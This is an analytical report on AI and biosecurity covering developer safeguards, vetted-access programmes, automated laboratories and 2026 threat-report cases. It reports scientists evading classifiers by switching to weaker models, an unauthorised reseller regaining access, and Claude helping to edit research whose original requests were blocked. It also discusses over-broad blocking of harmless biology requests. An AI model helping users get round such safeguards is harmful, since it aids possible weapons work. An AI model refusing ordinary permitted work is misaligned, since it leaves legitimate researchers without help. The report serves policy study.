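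Outside reviewers of the published evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but criticised how the company had reached it. Anthropic relied heavily on the opinions of a small number of specialists, possibly fewer than ten. The reviewers estimated that the human participants in one automated test had received two to ten times the resources given to the model, so the model's score may understate its ability. Their most serious complaint was that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent check of the chemical and biological findings, though it had let outsiders examine other kinds of risk.

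SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also worked on the computer-based novice study, assesses models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These assessments are voluntary. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, pointed out in September 2026 that no US government policy required developers to assess their models for biological risks, according to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026).

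Some people argue that the debate focuses too much on models and that controlling materials matters more. If a project can't succeed without certain materials, a check by the supplier can stop it whichever model the person used, even one with no safeguards. Chan and colleagues call made-to-order DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule. The Belfer Center, a policy institute at Harvard, considers DNA order screening a major area for stronger access rules and describes companies' own safety policies as useful but vulnerable to competitive pressure. However, neither source ranks materials above models, and Chan and colleagues want controls on both.

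Anthropic argued the opposite in 2025. As biological materials and standard equipment become cheaper and easier to get, the difficulty of obtaining them stops fewer people, so lack of knowledge becomes a more important barrier and AI becomes more able to remove it. The same trend could equally justify tighter control of materials. Whether that would do more good than restricting AI depends on the attacker. Control of materials is most useful against a lone novice, who has no institution to order through, and less useful against scientists at an established laboratory, who can buy what they need for legitimate work.

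*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70% thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The experts worried most about less-skilled attackers, but laboratory evidence that AI helps this group is still weak.

### Five biology cases from September 2026

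The users in the five biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report all appeared to be working scientists, several with state support, in places where Anthropic does not offer its service. The company withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries. It described no use of a biology plugin, and none of the cases involved a Fable or Mythos model.

In May 2026 a safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have given a virus new or stronger properties. The applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to an unauthorised service used by dozens of life scientists, some with military connections. Anthropic did not name the model. The classifier blocked the original requests, but Claude later helped to edit write-ups of the same research.

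Over several weeks, another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about a virus with pandemic potential. The plans were at an early stage, but the researcher seemed to belong to a credible institution whose laboratory probably had samples of the virus. The researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weaker models, because the classifiers on stronger ones block such work. Anthropic judged that the models had given mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and that the uplift was limited.

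A much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for a state-associated infectious disease laboratory, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The research concerned how a group of viruses disables immune defences, and its stated aim was to weaken a virus, so the classifier did not block it. The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen a virus's ability to disable those defences.

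The remaining two cases concerned toxins, and Anthropic did not say which models the researchers used. One researcher built a catalogue of natural toxins and a system for designing variants, and said the goal was to find painkillers and other drugs. The other redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The classifier allowed most of this work. Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from getting help with known weapons capable of catastrophe, while these researchers were specialists working on new compounds.

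In three of the five cases, Anthropic's safeguards did not stop the work, and the company acted only after investigating the accounts. The headline of Volz's New York Times report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, blurs this by suggesting that the safeguards were what stopped the work.

Anthropic could not determine what the scientists intended, because this kind of research can lead to a treatment or a weapon and the conversations look much the same in either case. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether the research at the military institute "was meant to be weaponised". Even an honest answer from the researcher might not help, because scientists may not know the purpose of their own work. Most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme believed they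 were doing basic or defensive research.

Outside experts disagree about the evidence. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who saw the report before publication, called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could tell from the report whether the research was linked to a weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to see the researchers' publications, their funding, their institutions' connections and other evidence that the country has such a programme. Armies also study diseases to protect their own troops. Evading Anthropic's restrictions might indicate secrecy, or only that the scientists wanted the best tools available.

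Koblentz's reading fits the published facts better. Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. It presented the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want its models for dual-use work, not that an attack was near. In a separate review of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases also don't measure uplift, because nobody knows how far the same scientists would have got without Claude.

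Anthropic could act without proving intent. It banned the accounts it had identified and used the findings to adjust its safeguards. In both toxin cases, it banned the accounts for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. In the case involving the military institute, it also worked with partners to shut down the networks behind the unauthorised service, and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities. The operator of that service regained access to Claude within days.

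## Automated laboratories and accidents

The novices in Active Site's trial had to do every step by hand, and few of them completed the full sequence. An agent that controls laboratory machines could do some of that work. It could also read the results and change the next experiment without waiting for a person to report back.

An agent can order an experiment from an outside laboratory or operate the equipment itself. Claude's protein designs, for example, went to the companies Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience. Using an outside laboratory is slow, since testing still takes weeks according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, but the staff there can question or refuse an order. If the agent operates the equipment itself, there may be no one to do this, so whoever runs the laboratory has to decide at what point someone will check the work.

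In an automated laboratory, an agent's errors also have physical consequences. A bad clause in a contract review has no effect until a lawyer accepts it, but a robot may carry out a bad instruction immediately. Usually this would only waste a sample. In a laboratory that holds infectious material, it could cause a spill or infect a worker.

### The AutoDNA laboratory

Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and run it. Nature published their paper on 4 November 2026. According to 江 (2026), in the China Science Daily newspaper report *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, experts in earlier automated laboratories usually set up the instruments and fixed the procedure in advance, and AI helped only with separate stages such as searching the literature. AutoDNA's agents handle the whole cycle, in which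 they search the literature, choose reagents, design the procedure, write the code that drives the machines, analyse the results and revise the plan.

The system can work with more than 20 kinds of equipment, according to InternetUA's *У Китаї створили лабораторію, якою керує штучний інтелект* (2026). For each machine, the builders wrote a plain-language description of what it can do and a standard way to operate it from code. These work much like a connector in a plugin.

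In one demonstration, AutoDNA stored a message in DNA and read it back correctly. The full cycle took 11,382 hardware operations, which made it a demanding test of reliability. If one operation in a thousand had failed, the run would have had about 11 failures. In another demonstration, the system tested a sample for a cancer-related mutation, and its result matched that of an earlier clinical test.

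Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents and refilled supplies. They also stepped in after a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results.

The paper shows that a laboratory can build much of the manual skill for this kind of experiment into its equipment. As Turner notes, AutoDNA still relies on human expertise, but the person who requests the experiment doesn't have to supply it. How much a novice could gain would therefore depend partly on whether the laboratory's owners let that person use the system. The paper does not show that a novice could use AutoDNA for dangerous work. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, with no work on cells or animals, and the researchers did not measure uplift.

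People did similar chores in an earlier project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with an automated laboratory that customers can use remotely. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein without living cells, the laboratory tested them, and the model used the results to design the next round. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that this process cut the cost per gram of protein by 40% compared with the previous best method and raised the amount of protein per litre by 27%.

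Early in that project, repeat measurements of the same mixture sometimes differed by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff had to adjust the reagents by hand, which brought the typical difference down to 17%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*. Without that correction, the model might have chosen its next experiments based on noise.

An automated laboratory can also produce claims faster than people can check them. In 2023, a paper in Nature reported that A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory, had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. The paper later had to be corrected because outside researchers questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

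### Anthropic's own laboratory

Anthropic has run a biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area since spring 2026 and confirmed its existence in September. The company says the laboratory works only at biosafety levels 1 and 2, the two lowest of four levels, and does not handle pathogens that can infect humans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). Level 2 laboratories can ordinarily work with some microbes that cause human disease, so Anthropic's rule on pathogens is stricter than level 2 requires.

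Anthropic also says that human scientists do all the laboratory work, so its first announced result divided the work very differently from AutoDNA. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria and picked out an enzyme system that Anthropic considers new. A biologist in Copenhagen says his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years without publishing. Anthropic does not yet know what the system does.

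This division of labour may change. One person familiar with the laboratory told Reuters that Anthropic wants Claude to direct robots with limited human intervention (*Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program*, reposted by Ya Libnan, 2026). In August the company launched the Model Hardware Standard, which lets Claude control laboratory equipment and correct errors in an experiment (Deutscher, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that Claude may one day run laboratory equipment itself, "but we aren't doing that today". A spokesperson told Reuters that the company considers human oversight essential for safety.

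Bot Mutiny points out that Anthropic's announcement describes no outside oversight of the laboratory, such as a biosafety committee or an external audit. The laboratory may have both, but so far the public has only Anthropic's short account of how it works. No one has reported any harm or broken rule there.

### Preventing accidents and preventing attacks

Biosafety means preventing accidents, such as a dropped sample, and biosecurity means preventing theft and deliberate harm. Many precautions help with both. A locked freezer keeps out thieves as well as untrained colleagues, and an inventory reveals a missing tube whether someone stole it or mislaid it.

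AutoDNA tests the code for its instruments in a simulation before running it, which might catch a mistake such as taking a measurement before the sample is in the machine. But an experiment can be harmful even if its code has no errors. James Zou, who wrote a commentary accompanying the Nature paper, therefore argues that automated laboratories should also screen proposed experiments before conducting them.

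Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, thinks AutoDNA may leave people with too little control. He told Nature's news service, in remarks that Turner quotes, that whoever starts an experiment is then "not in the loop" and cannot keep track of it. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, replied that the laboratory would need its own biosafety and biosecurity plan, with points at which a person must authorise the work and a way to monitor and pause experiments in progress.

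### Whether more experiments will mean more accidents

Most discussion of AI and biology concerns deliberate attacks. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, by Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman, argues that accidents deserve more attention. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published it in August 2026.

The argument starts from the long record of laboratory accidents in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes. AI makes advanced biology easier and draws more people into it, so the total number of accidents may rise even if each experiment is no riskier than before. Some of the newcomers will be what GovAI calls "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists, poorly funded laboratories and start-ups with no safety staff. Most of them mean no harm, but they may handle dangerous materials outside or at the edges of the usual safety systems.

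An example with invented numbers shows why this last group matters. Suppose AI increases the number of experiments by 20%, and all the new ones take place in laboratories where accidents are five times as likely as elsewhere. The number of accidents would double, because the new experiments would cause as many as all the existing ones.

The evidence for the argument is uneven. GovAI describes laboratory accidents as frequent but usually less serious than deliberate misuse. To predict how many more accidents there will be, researchers would need to know the accident rate per experiment and how it differs between well-run and poorly run laboratories. Counts of reported accidents can't establish this, because a careful laboratory may report more of them than a careless one. GovAI proposes a central registry of AI-related incidents and near misses, which would help to provide the missing data.

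There is also little evidence so far on how many new people AI is bringing into laboratory work. In Active Site's trial, novices with AI did not complete the core tasks more often than those without it. This is only partly reassuring, because failed experiments can cause accidents too. A beginner who fails at a difficult experiment may be more likely to spill something than an expert who succeeds.

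Automation could lower the accident rate. The trade publication GEN reports that combining AI with laboratory automation should reduce human error. The article is about reproducibility rather than safety, but the same machines could also keep people further from hazardous material. However, someone has to go in when a machine fails, as AutoDNA's staff did, and that person may be less practised than someone who does the work every day.

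GovAI is probably right about the direction of the risk in small laboratories with no safety staff, because these are the least likely to own expensive robots and the most likely to lack training. In large, well-run laboratories, the effect could go either way. The harm in either kind of laboratory depends heavily on the materials. For example, running ten times as many experiments with harmless DNA would ruin many more samples but would not cause an outbreak.

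### Checks outside the model

An institution can review a project before it starts, a laboratory can control how the work is done, and a supplier can decide whether to fill an order. These checks apply whether a person or an agent planned the experiment.

*Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks* (Hattab, 2026) adapts a standard form of institutional review to biology research that uses AI. Reviewers identify whether a project could do harm, weigh its risks against its benefits, and then decide whether it may go ahead. They repeat the review as the work develops. This repetition matters most when an agent runs the experiments, because the agent could revise an approved plan several times within a week in response to results. The committee would need to approve limits, such as which materials the agent may use, as well as the first plan.

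The laboratory then has to enforce those limits. Ordinary biosafety policies include staff training, physical containment and reporting near misses. For laboratories run by agents, Turner recommends screening experiments before they run, controlling access and recording who authorised the work. GovAI wants containment standards for such laboratories that include stop conditions, which halt an experiment until someone has reviewed it. An unexpected result might be one condition, since an agent built to keep improving its results might otherwise carry on.

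Suppliers of biological materials can check who is buying, whether the buyer has a legitimate use for the product, and whether the product needs closer examination. A company that runs experiments for remote customers can make the same checks on the work it is hired to do. When an agent places the order, the supplier still needs to know which person or institution is responsible for it.

In the United States, the duty to carry out these checks comes partly from law and partly from funding conditions. The National Institutes of Health has long required institutions that receive its money for work with engineered DNA to have a biosafety committee. A company without such funding can set one up voluntarily. Rules are stricter for a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. With few exceptions, a laboratory that holds any of them must register with the Federal Select Agent Program and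 report losses and accidental releases, whoever pays for the research.

A 2024 federal framework required federally funded researchers to buy made-to-order DNA from suppliers that screen customers and orders. Many large suppliers already screened both under an industry agreement. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework and to replace the government's policy on reviewing high-risk pathogen research. A laboratory that plans to let an agent order materials should therefore check the current terms of its grants rather than rely on the 2024 documents.

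GovAI proposes extending such requirements to people whom no institution supervises. Anyone who wanted access to an AI model with high-risk biological abilities would first have to show that they meet biosafety standards. Insurers, funders and investors would also take those standards into account. This would give small laboratories a reason to improve, but it would add costs that a university can absorb more easily than a start-up.

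## How developers restrict biology capabilities

Developers let almost anyone install a biology plugin but keep their strongest biology models for organisations they have vetted. OpenAI's Life Sciences plugin is free, but installing it does not give the user access to GPT-Rosalind, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Anthropic made a similar choice with an app it released in June 2026, which brings together the software researchers use most, according to its *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026). HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the app runs on the company's existing models and that scientists need no special access to use it.

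### What OpenAI protects when the plugin is free

The plugin contains little that needs protecting. Its skills describe common research tasks, and its connectors link to public databases that a biologist could open in a browser. OpenAI withholds the specialist model, GPT-Rosalind, so the restriction covers only what GPT-Rosalind can do beyond a general model using the same plugin.

On the published evidence, that difference was modest when OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026. The model beat GPT-5.4 on only about half the kinds of task in *LABBench2*. OpenAI's announcement does not compare the two models on work that could help someone cause harm, which is the comparison that matters most here. Each new general model also improves what a free user can do with the plugin, so OpenAI has to keep improving the restricted model to keep it ahead. OpenAI has since added GPT-6 Rosalind Research,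 which it offers to a limited set of approved organisations.

OpenAI's general models also withhold detail in dual-use areas, even when used with the plugin. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with good aims. Vetted institutions in the programme get more detailed answers in these areas, though OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weapons. For a skilled biologist with bad intentions, permission to get these answers could be more useful than the specialist training, since a model's knowledge is no use if it won't answer.

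Anthropic applies different safeguards to the same model depending on who it is for. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted organisations and has looser safeguards.

### How a request falls back to a weaker model

Anthropic enforces the limits on Fable with safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and outputs. The classifiers it introduced in May 2025 blocked only "a narrow class" of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it set them to block almost all biology. A less capable model usually answers blocked requests instead.

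The classifier checks the user's message and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and material from connectors, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. If a graduate student asks Fable 5.2, the current version, to summarise a folder of papers about a virus, one of the papers can trigger a block even if the student's message is harmless. Biology plugins make blocks more likely because they are designed to bring in such material.

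If the classifier flags the request, Claude runs it again on Claude Opus 5. The student sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The conversation stays with Opus 5 until the student switches back, which may cause another fallback if the flagged request is still in the conversation. Opus 5 has its own safeguards and may also block the request. A student who would rather stop than get a weaker model's answer can turn off automatic switching, and the conversation will then pause when a request is flagged.

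Companies that build their own software on Claude have to set up the fallback themselves. If they don't, a blocked request stops. According to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), the refusal arrives as a successful response with a refusal code, not as an error. A program that checks only for errors could therefore treat a refused step as finished, and the mistake would be easy to miss in a long automated analysis.

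Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, including those it blocks by mistake. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and it says biology is among the categories where its classifiers make the fewest mistakes.

A fallback from Fable to Opus 5 hinders an honest user less than a refusal because Opus 5 can still do a lot of biology. This also limits the fallback as a safeguard, since it withholds only Fable's extra ability. In one case in Anthropic's September threat report, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on how viruses disable immune defences.

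Anthropic has since had to restrict a cheaper model, Claude Opus 5.5, as well. It has biology classifiers similar to Fable's and sends dual-use requests to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Protein-design scores help to explain the restriction. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6%, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations could use, and 85.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Because Opus 5.5 had overtaken Mythos 5.1, a restriction tied to a model's name would soon have been out of date.

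### Why intent is hard to read

A classifier screens requests by their content, but in biology the same request can come from someone developing a treatment or someone planning harm. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to prevent. Another example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. Blocking all work on isolating toxins would have blocked this research, but if a classifier allowed any toxin work with a stated medical purpose, people planning harm could get through by lying about their purpose.

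At launch, Anthropic deliberately set the classifier to block a wide "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless, as well as harmful and dual-use ones. Anthropic reasoned that this would let it release Fable 5 to everyone else without waiting weeks or months for a more precise classifier. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that AI researchers objected as soon as they learned of the rerouting. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* quotes an observer's joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made", and reports that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

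Over several weeks Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, and described harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training examples from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

The new version arrived in August 2026 and cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5 could help far more often with questions about symptoms, laboratory results, clinical work and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

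The effect on users varied by product. IntuitionLabs reports that total fallbacks, including those for cybersecurity, fell by 67% on Claude.ai, 55% on Cowork, 17% in Claude Code and 7% on the platform for software developers. If biology fallbacks fell by 85% on each product and other fallbacks did not change, biology had caused about 79% of all fallbacks on Claude.ai but only 8% on the developer platform. Most of the people Anthropic had been blocking on its website were therefore probably asking about biology, and many of them may have only wanted help understanding a blood test.

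The update did much less for professional biologists. Anthropic intends to block dual-use work no matter who asks, so if a vaccine researcher asks a harmless virology question and gets Opus 5 instead of Fable, the company would not consider that a mistake, though the researcher would. The 85% therefore measures progress only on blocks that Anthropic itself considers unnecessary. In the same announcement, the company says Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

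### Ten harmful requests in a million

Even an accurate classifier will block far more harmless requests than harmful ones if harmful ones are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and that the classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. On average, it blocks 9.5 harmful requests and about 20,000 harmless ones, so roughly one blocked request in 2,100 is harmful.

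If developers cut false positives by 85%, the classifier wrongly blocks 0.3% of harmless requests instead of 2%. It still catches 9.5 harmful requests but blocks about 3,000 harmless ones, 17,000 fewer than before. Even then, only about one blocked request in 317 is harmful.

A block is therefore very weak evidence against the person who sent the request. A developer that banned everyone its classifier flagged would ban hundreds of honest users for each dangerous one, which is a good reason to redirect requests instead. Human review also becomes more practical, because staff who could never read 20,000 flagged conversations might manage 3,000, especially if they started with accounts flagged repeatedly.

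The share of blocked requests that are harmful can rise even while the safeguard gets worse. Suppose the retrained classifier caught only 90% of harmful requests. It would miss one harmful request per million requests, twice the previous average of 0.5. Yet the share of blocked requests that are harmful would still rise from one in 2,100 to about one in 334. To judge an update like Anthropic's, an outsider needs to know how many harmful requests the classifier missed before and after it. Anthropic's announcement gives the drop in fallbacks but neither of those numbers.

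IntuitionLabs reports that Anthropic's safeguards refused 94.2% of the hazardous prompts in a test by SecureBio, close to the hypothetical 95%. The refusal rate could be lower for a careful attacker, whose requests may be harder to catch than a fixed set of test prompts.

Attackers would also send more than one request. If a classifier had an independent 95% chance of blocking each of ten harmful requests, there would be a 40% chance that at least one got through. The classifier would almost certainly block at least one, which would give the developer a reason to look at the account. Real requests from one person are not independent, but the example shows why a developer needs to watch accounts as well as single messages.

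Making a classifier stricter doesn't easily resolve the trade-off between preventing misuse and allowing harmless requests. *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025) tested a biology safety system at several levels of strictness. The strictest level resisted attempts to get around it better than the level below, but it also blocked more harmless requests. The level below already blocked 6.7% of harmless requests.

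Knowing more about the user can help in cases where a stricter classifier can't. A virology question from a known vaccine laboratory is less worrying than the same question from an anonymous account, so a developer that knows who is asking can allow more. Anthropic says it already considers some signs of an account's trustworthiness when it refines its safeguards. Trusted access goes further, because the developer checks the organisation before relaxing any safeguards.

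### OpenAI's Discovery and Research tiers

OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind only to business customers in the United States and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September 2026. To be eligible, an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved users in a secure system. The head of an American university laboratory can apply separately through the Rosalind Academic Plan.

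Approval comes at one of two levels, Discovery or Research. Discovery is for everyday scientific work such as reading papers, analysing data, interpreting laboratory procedures and planning experiments. Research is for what OpenAI calls frontier biological work, and includes GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Each level has its own safeguards, and Discovery customers must pass another review to move up to Research.

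OpenAI monitors Discovery customers more strictly than Research customers, even though Research unlocks more capabilities. A likely reason is that it vets Research applicants more closely before granting access, so it relies less on monitoring them afterwards. This works only if the initial vetting is good, and an approval may become outdated as a laboratory's staff and projects change.

A member with authority to represent the organisation describes the research and the intended use. After OpenAI's review, a verified owner or administrator accepts the terms and activates the service. The administrator then decides who can select the model. At a university, approval for one laboratory does not cover another department, even if both use the same email domain.

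Both tiers cover only internal work by authorised staff. Customers may not share login details or build GPT-Rosalind into a product that outsiders can use. Otherwise, an approved company could resell access to people OpenAI had never checked, much as an unauthorised service did with Claude in one of Anthropic's September cases. A researcher who leaves the approved workspace, or whose administrator withdraws permission, loses access to GPT-Rosalind but can still use the plugin with a general model.

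### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

In May 2025, Anthropic was exempting some customers from its biology classifiers. According to its report on the safeguards of the time, it manually checked whether each organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and protected its information well. Many more scientists needed exemptions once Fable 5 blocked most biology.

In August 2026 Anthropic was building a larger scheme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. R&D World reported that by September this scheme was the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gave selected American organisations access to Mythos by invitation. Anthropic has since opened the program to applications. An organisation qualifies if it does legitimate life-science research and needs Claude for its own research and development.

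The programme gives verified organisations access to Mythos, which isn't available to the public, and looser biology safeguards on the publicly available Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic describes the new safeguards as more permissive, but some blocks remain. IntuitionLabs notes that Mythos 5.1 has classifiers for the same categories of risk as Fable 5, so even a verified scientist may get a refusal.

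By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse. Drug companies may dislike this because their prompts can contain unpublished compounds or trial results. Anthropic is developing an alternative in which automated monitoring runs on prompts and responses stored in the customer's own systems. This would protect trade secrets better, but Anthropic's staff might have less to examine when something looked wrong.

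On Anthropic's developer platform, an organisation receives approval, and its administrator assigns that approval to one or more workspaces. Some programmes limit the number of people. If an organisation exceeds the limit, its assigned workspaces lose access until it removes someone, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*. A laboratory manager who adds a researcher beyond the limit could therefore interrupt everyone else's work.

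Customers can also lose access through no fault of their own. An earlier model, Mythos 5, became unavailable because of American export controls. Anthropic later restored access for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. A foreign laboratory that plans a long project around a restricted American model therefore risks losing access even if it follows the rules.

These checks are better at establishing identity than intent. A check that users had real scientific jobs would probably have passed the scientists in Anthropic's September cases, although their location would have excluded them. A review of the proposed research might also have raised questions, but reviewers would have faced the same difficulty as the classifier, though with more time and documents.

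### Matching the checks to the risk

Many academic groups build AI tools trained on biological data, such as programs that predict how a protein folds or how a virus might change. Most have no staff to vet users. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose rules for these groups, based on how much a tool could help someone cause harm. They wrote the framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) after interviewing developers, funders and other experts.

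The framework has four levels of risk. Developers should release a tool openly only at level 1, where it has very little capability that someone could misuse. At the other three levels, users have to pass a test of legitimacy that gets stricter as the risk rises.

The form of access matters as much as the tool. A developer can host a model on its own computers and let people send it questions, or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. People who have the weights can run the model unmonitored, change it, remove its built-in safeguards and pass it on. With a hosted model, the developer can monitor use and cut off a user's access. Carter and Butchello therefore accept lighter checks on users for a hosted model than for a downloadable one that poses the same risk.

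Some developers already make this distinction, though partly for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, but gives the weights only to people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. That rule protects DeepMind's business better than it protects the public, since a scientist intending harm might well work at a university.

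Judged by this framework, OpenAI's approach is reasonable. The plugin's text files and links to public databases would probably belong at the lowest level, and OpenAI keeps GPT-Rosalind on its own computers and checks users before giving them access. However, the framework was not written for general models, and a general model with a biology plugin may be able to do more than one would expect from looking at each separately. A developer would have to assess the two together, and do so again whenever it released a stronger model.

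Some of the experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed thought that offering a biology tool as a hosted service with basic checks could make it harder for large language models and other bots to use it. But a verified scientist may have good reasons to send an agent to use the tool, so its owner would need to be able to trace the agent to an approved person rather than just exclude all automated users.

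### The cost to honest researchers

Researchers lose time when a classifier blocks them, and they may also be unable to repeat their own work. If the system falls back to another model partway through a conversation, two runs of the same analysis can come from different models. IntuitionLabs advises research teams to record which model answered each request and to repeat any important analysis.

Anthropic's main reply is that biologists can still use a strong model. Opus 5 does not switch to another model for biology questions, and its safeguards are similar to those of the older Opus 4.8. In August 2026, Anthropic offered scientists around the world 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for a year, but biologists and chemists who accepted were still limited to Opus models for their research.

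Safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly when results are averaged over many fields of science. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents on research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. This average is a poor guide to the effect on a virologist, whose work may trigger the safeguards much more often.

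These restrictions may also be unfair. Anthropic used Mythos and Opus models for its protein-design results while it blocked life-science research in its most capable public model. The company is working on drug development itself, so it was in effect deciding when potential competitors could use its best tool. Its safety reasons may be sincere, but they would be easier to trust if someone outside the company reviewed refused applications.

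Nobody has measured how much these restrictions slow legitimate research or how much they reduce the risk of an attack, so the two are hard to weigh against each other. Blocking a vaccine researcher delays useful work slightly, but this may happen thousands of times. Letting one attacker through might contribute to a catastrophe or might make no difference. Given that uncertainty, Anthropic's decision to start with strict limits and loosen them later is sensible, because it can correct an unnecessary block within weeks. The argument gets weaker the longer professional researchers have to wait for access.

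### Small and foreign laboratories

Vetting is easiest for large companies, which already have security departments, someone authorised to sign and contracts with the AI developers. A three-person start-up may have none of these, and an independent researcher has no institution to vouch for them. OpenAI's academic route helps small laboratories, but only at American universities. To qualify, a university laboratory elsewhere has to belong to an organisation with a suitable business agreement.

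Carter and Butchello treat fair access as one of their two main principles, alongside matching restrictions to risk. They want developers to publish clear criteria, apply them consistently, and design them so that researchers in unusual circumstances can still qualify. They also want funders to provide cheap or free computing to tool developers who manage access properly. Hosted models could make access safer, and could also widen it because laboratories would not need to own expensive computers.

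Some exclusion of small laboratories may be justified. GovAI's argument about accidents applies most to laboratories with no safety staff, and OpenAI's demand for strong governance would screen out many of these. But size is a poor measure of safety, because a small laboratory that works only on computers can't spill anything, while a large state institute can meet every organisational requirement and still do worrying research. A fairer scheme would judge the proposed work first and require safeguards in proportion to it. It might let a university or public body vouch for researchers who have no security department.

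### Models that anyone can download

None of these checks applies to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users need no account, and nobody can withdraw the model later. They could also use Anthropic's open-source plugins, because much of the know-how and data in them could work with another developer's agent.

Claude relied on open-source design programs for Anthropic's protein-design results, so part of the ability behind those results is already publicly available. Restricting Claude withholds only its judgement about how to use the programs. As open-weight models improve, more people will be able to get similar judgement elsewhere.

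Restricting access to a model's biology capabilities gives only temporary protection. If an open-weight model matched the restricted one after six months, the restriction would have delayed anyone able to run the open model by about six months. That delay is much more useful if governments and suppliers use it to set up defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as checks on DNA orders.

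Developers can use Carter and Butchello's framework to lengthen the delay for specialist biology tools. A developer can publish a tool's code so that other scientists can check the method, but withhold the weights. It can even publish the training data if most people can't afford the computing needed to train the model. If the data is not already public, controlling access to it also makes the model harder to copy. These measures work only if the developer adopts them before publishing the weights.

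Another advantage of hosted models over open-weight ones is that the developer can see misuse. Anthropic could find its September cases and act on them because the scientists were using Claude on its systems. If the same scientists had run an open-weight model in their own institute, no AI company would have known. This is also a reason to avoid overly broad restrictions on hosted models, since developers can't monitor the work of honest biologists who switch to open-weight models because of them.

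## When an AI agent's legal help counts as practising law without a licence

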